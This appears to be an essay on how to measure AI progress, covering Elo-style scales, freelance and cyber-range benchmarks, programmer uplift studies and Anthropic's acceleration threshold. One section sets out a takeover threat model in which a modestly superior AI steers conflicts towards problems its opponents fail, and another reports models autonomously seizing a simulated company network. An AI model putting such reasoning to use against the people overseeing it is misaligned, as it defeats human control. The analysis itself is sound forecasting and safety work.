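The system's contest results would seem to level off, while the total value of its work would grow by 78% a year. On the job with the threshold, it would show no progress for three years and then suddenly become able to do the work.

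Even the change in contest results looks gentle only from the winner's side. As the rating gap grows steadily, the human expert's win rate falls almost exponentially, from one contest in 2 at the start to about one in 4 after two years, one in 11 after four and one in 101 after eight.

The stakes matter too, because gains that look small in a single contest can be the ones a team needs most. Suppose a company's security team has a lead over the people trying to break into its network, and a single break-in would be a disaster. Increasing that lead from 400 points to 800 raises the team's chance of stopping any one attempt only from 91% to 99%, but it raises the chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts from 39% to 91%.

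### Decades to an IQ of 1,000, two years to lose a conflict

The commentator who equated a tenfold increase in effective compute, about a year's growth, with 50 IQ points drew both a reassuring and an alarming conclusion from that estimate. At that pace, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 years. The commentator expected AI systems in the early 2030s to score perhaps 300 to 500, far above any human but "not exactly godlike".

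The same essay argues that a lead of 100 points, or about two years of progress, is enough to decide a conflict. The side that is ahead can find problems that it reliably solves and its opponent reliably fails, and then steer the conflict towards them. The commentator imagined ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, each of whom reliably beats the one below. An AI with an IQ of 250 might therefore be able to take over the world if its makers had failed to give it acceptable goals. This would not require an intelligence explosion. If progress merely doubled in speed, the two years would shrink to one, which might be too short for safety research to keep up.

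The two conclusions are compatible because one is about reaching a distant level and the other is about pulling away from an opponent whose rating stays fixed. Human intelligence isn't rising by 50 points a year, so steady progress in AI also steadily widens its lead over humans.

It is less clear that a 100-point IQ lead would decide a conflict. On the commentator's figures for test questions, such a lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by 6,561, equivalent to about 1,530 Elo points. If it multiplied the odds of winning a conflict by as much, the weaker side would have almost no chance. But conflicts also depend on weapons, money, numbers and luck. If each IQ point changed the log-odds of winning by only a tenth as much, the side with the 100-point lead would win 71% of the time. Even in chess, where the only luck comes from the players' own mistakes, an extra pawn makes up for about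 150 rating points at club level.

The commentator answers that the smarter side would avoid conflicts where numbers and luck count. That is plausible for an AI system that can choose when and how to act, but less plausible for a closely watched one with no money or weapons. The danger of a 100-point lead therefore depends partly on what people let the system control.

### Rivals and fixed standards

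Lewis argues that most of life isn't like chess, because people are usually trying to solve a problem rather than beat someone. If two law firms both buy better AI systems, each may win as many cases against the other as before. But a disease doesn't get harder to cure as medical research improves, so every improvement brings a cure closer.

Even with a fixed standard, the same line can have very different consequences, as two of Lewis's examples show. An autopilot is useful only if it almost never fails. A system that looks for scientific breakthroughs could transform a field even if most of its attempts fail, provided scientists can recognise the successes. Suppose both tasks are equally difficult, and a system gains 100 points a year on them. If one success in a hundred is enough for research, the system becomes useful eight years before it reaches a 50% success rate. If the autopilot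 may fail only once in a million flights, it becomes useful 24 years after that point. (This assumes that the logistic curve holds for such rare failures, which nobody has shown.)

Competition can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in outcomes. In another of Lewis's examples, one job applicant is 10% more productive than another. How often she gets the job depends on how accurately employers judge productivity. If their estimate of each applicant is typically off by 5 percentage points, she gets 92% of the offers, which is equivalent to a lead of about 430 Elo points. If their estimates are typically off by 50 percentage points, she gets 56% of the offers, a lead of about 40 Elo points. In both cases, she does 10% more work than the other applicant would.

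The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that competes with a worker at the same price. Suppose the system starts out 10% less productive than the worker and gains five percentage points a year. With the more accurate employer, its share of the offers rises from 8% to 24%, 50%, 76% and, after four years, 92%. The average amount of work done in each job has risen by only about a tenth, but the system now has nearly all the jobs. Someone who looked only at productivity would have seen slow, steady progress and might have found it reassuring.

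### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test in which AI agents attempt freelance projects that people have already paid for. The score is the percentage of results that are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

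| Way of describing the change | Size |
|---|---|
| Increase in the success rate | 39 percentage points |
| Ratio of the success rates | 16.5 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 40% |
| Change in Elo-style points | 575 |
| Failed projects for each success | From 39 to 1.4 |

The last row is probably the most useful to a client, who has to check the failures as well as the successes. Suppose a company has 100 projects that would each cost $1,000 to give to a freelancer. It has an AI agent try them all, at negligible cost, and spends $100 checking each result. At a success rate of 2.5%, the company spends $10,000 on checking to save $2,500 in freelance fees. At 41.3%, it spends the same amount to save $41,300. The company breaks even at 10%, a threshold that agents crossed within those 13 months.

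Epoch's index rose by about 15 points on its trend line over the same period. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that would multiply the odds of success by about 3.6. The odds on the Remote Labor Index rose 27-fold, which would need a slope above 5. One explanation is that freelance projects have many steps, and a single mistake may spoil the whole result. Another is that companies improved the skills these projects need faster than the skills most benchmarks test. In either case, a forecaster who extended Epoch's trend line would have predicted the index correctly but probably missed how much more paid work AI could do.

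### From never to every time

An even sharper example comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts cost a median of $168.

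In the figures Lee reported, GPT-6 Astra is only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, that is about three and a half months of ordinary progress.

A long chain of steps can produce such a break without any sudden change in ability. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 50 steps and that a model can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in one attempt in 200. At 99% per step it succeeds in 60% of attempts, and at 99.9% it succeeds in 95%. Each of these improvements in per-step reliability is worth about 400 points on an Elo-style scale. Testers who recorded how far each model got would see the improvement earlier than those who recorded only complete break-ins.

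The task was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Defenders would turn the test into a contest, and because they can use AI too, the result would depend on which side's systems were ahead and on how many attacks the defenders had to stop.

### Are programmers faster?

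AI time horizons grew about sixfold in 2025, from around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's experiments with experienced programmers show that these figures are only loosely related to the time people save.

In the early 2025 experiment, programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), ten programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

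In the returning programmers' results, the effect of AI on working time improved by about a third while horizons grew sixfold, but the true improvement was probably larger. METR considers the second experiment unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for part of the time, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without. So the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

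Programmers' own estimates are much higher. In July, METR (2026) listed self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold for Claude Mythos Preview and twofold in METR's own research, but advised caution about both. Anthropic also reported that its staff had merged eight times as many lines of code, though it is hard to tell how much research progress that represents.

METR avoided some of these problems in a pilot by giving everyone the same task. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each one to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

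This comparison doesn't depend on a scale, because it compares times to reach the same result. But it covers a single task whose success is easy to measure, and it compares two AI models with each other rather than with having no AI.

Faster coding also needn't mean more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output and employment didn't change to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Even without these delays, the gain is limited because coding is only part of the job. If half of a programmer's time goes into writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.6 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only make the job twice as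 fast.

### Money and employment

A firm that replaces its code reviewers as well as its programmers would escape that limit, so economists also look at whole companies and industries. The figures so far are mixed. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau estimate that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026.

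The McKinsey figure can stay flat while AI's effect grows, because the survey counts how many companies report any effect. A company whose gain rises from 1% of profits to 10% is counted once in each year. Similarly, scores on a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can stay flat while the test-taker improves.

Revenue has real units and a true zero, so its growth rate has a definite meaning. But accelerating revenue doesn't show that the technology is improving faster. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The acceleration is real, but it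 comes from the faster-growing company's rising share of the total. The changing mix of benchmarks might have affected Epoch's index in a similar way.

Revenue also depends on prices, which competition can push well below what a product is worth to customers. Revenue growth is still strong evidence against the view that AI has improved only on tests, because customers who multiply their spending several times over, year after year, presumably find the products useful.

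### The slope of an index as a safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and its risk assessments use the slope of a capability index to judge whether that has happened. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic checked for this change using its own version of Epoch's index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

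It tried three dates for the bend. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* give the slopes.

| Model at which the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All three ratios are close to the threshold or above it, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Interviews with its researchers suggested that the gains came from human work. The company also noted that the slope reflects how Mythos Preview was made, so it doesn't measure what the model will contribute to its successors. Several of the model's discoveries that were first reported as major had turned out to be smaller.

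Anthropic's remaining argument was that faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' work and computing power matter about equally, and estimates that a doubling at first requires researchers to be only four to nine times as fast. A fourfold gain is therefore far below Anthropic's threshold but may already meet Cotra's. Neither estimate comes from an experiment on AI research as a whole.

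Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about the slope, because the ratio of 4.3 depends on just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview accurately, and Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with nearly 6 for Mythos Preview.

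The rule also assumes that index points are equal steps in ability. Suppose progress stays at 15 points a year, and Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's. If ability were measured by the exponential of the index instead, the same progress would become nearly 1.9 times as fast every year, almost enough to cross the threshold without any change in how Anthropic does research. Nobody proposes using that scale for the policy, but whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on which scale the company chooses.

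METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from August to October 2026, after the system card's release, so their results bear on whether the bend lasted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

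The public can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can still fit other trends to the published chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. The difference between the effects of a jump and a steeper slope grows with time. If a score rises 15 points a year, a single jump of 6 points brings the three-year gain to 51 points, while doubling the slope brings it to 90.

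With so much uncertainty, a threshold at exactly 2 invites arguments about small differences. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

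A limit on how capable models may become requires much less of a scale than a limit on how fast they may improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To know whether a model has crossed such a limit, a company needs only the order of the scores. It is harder to know whether a given loss reliably corresponds to a dangerous ability. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore have quite different abilities.

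### Why not just watch what happens?

Lewis proposes giving up on a general measure of AI capability and instead debating specific consequences, each in its own units. For example, people could judge whether AI threatens computer security by looking at the number of attacks, the price of insurance and the results of tests like the UK institute's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes something similar for AI research, with companies publishing how much of their research AI does, where their computing power goes, and how well people oversee AI agents.

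Using specific measures is a good way to settle what a number means. People can care whether unemployment has doubled without having a theory of intelligence, and the freelance projects show more directly than any index whether an agent's work is good enough to use. Specific measures also make it harder to disguise a disagreement about values as one about scales.

But consequences can arrive too late to act on, because companies need time to reorganise their work and statisticians need time to collect figures. Suppose a system gains 100 points a year on human experts, and the results of their contests become public two years late. When the public learns that the system wins 64% of the time, the system already wins 85% of the time. If the consequences appear only above a threshold, the figures give no warning, because they stay at zero until two years after the system crosses it.

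Lewis acknowledges the delay and suggests extrapolating trends in economic figures too. That helps only if the trend has started. A forecaster can extrapolate revenue, but not an outcome that shows no trend until a threshold is reached. A rating at least keeps changing before then, although it can't show where the threshold is.

The most useful warnings therefore come from testing for the outcome itself, in versions ranging from easy to hard, before it can happen in the real world. In April 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's models beat the institute's hardest network by December, so anyone who took the April result as a warning had about eight months to prepare.
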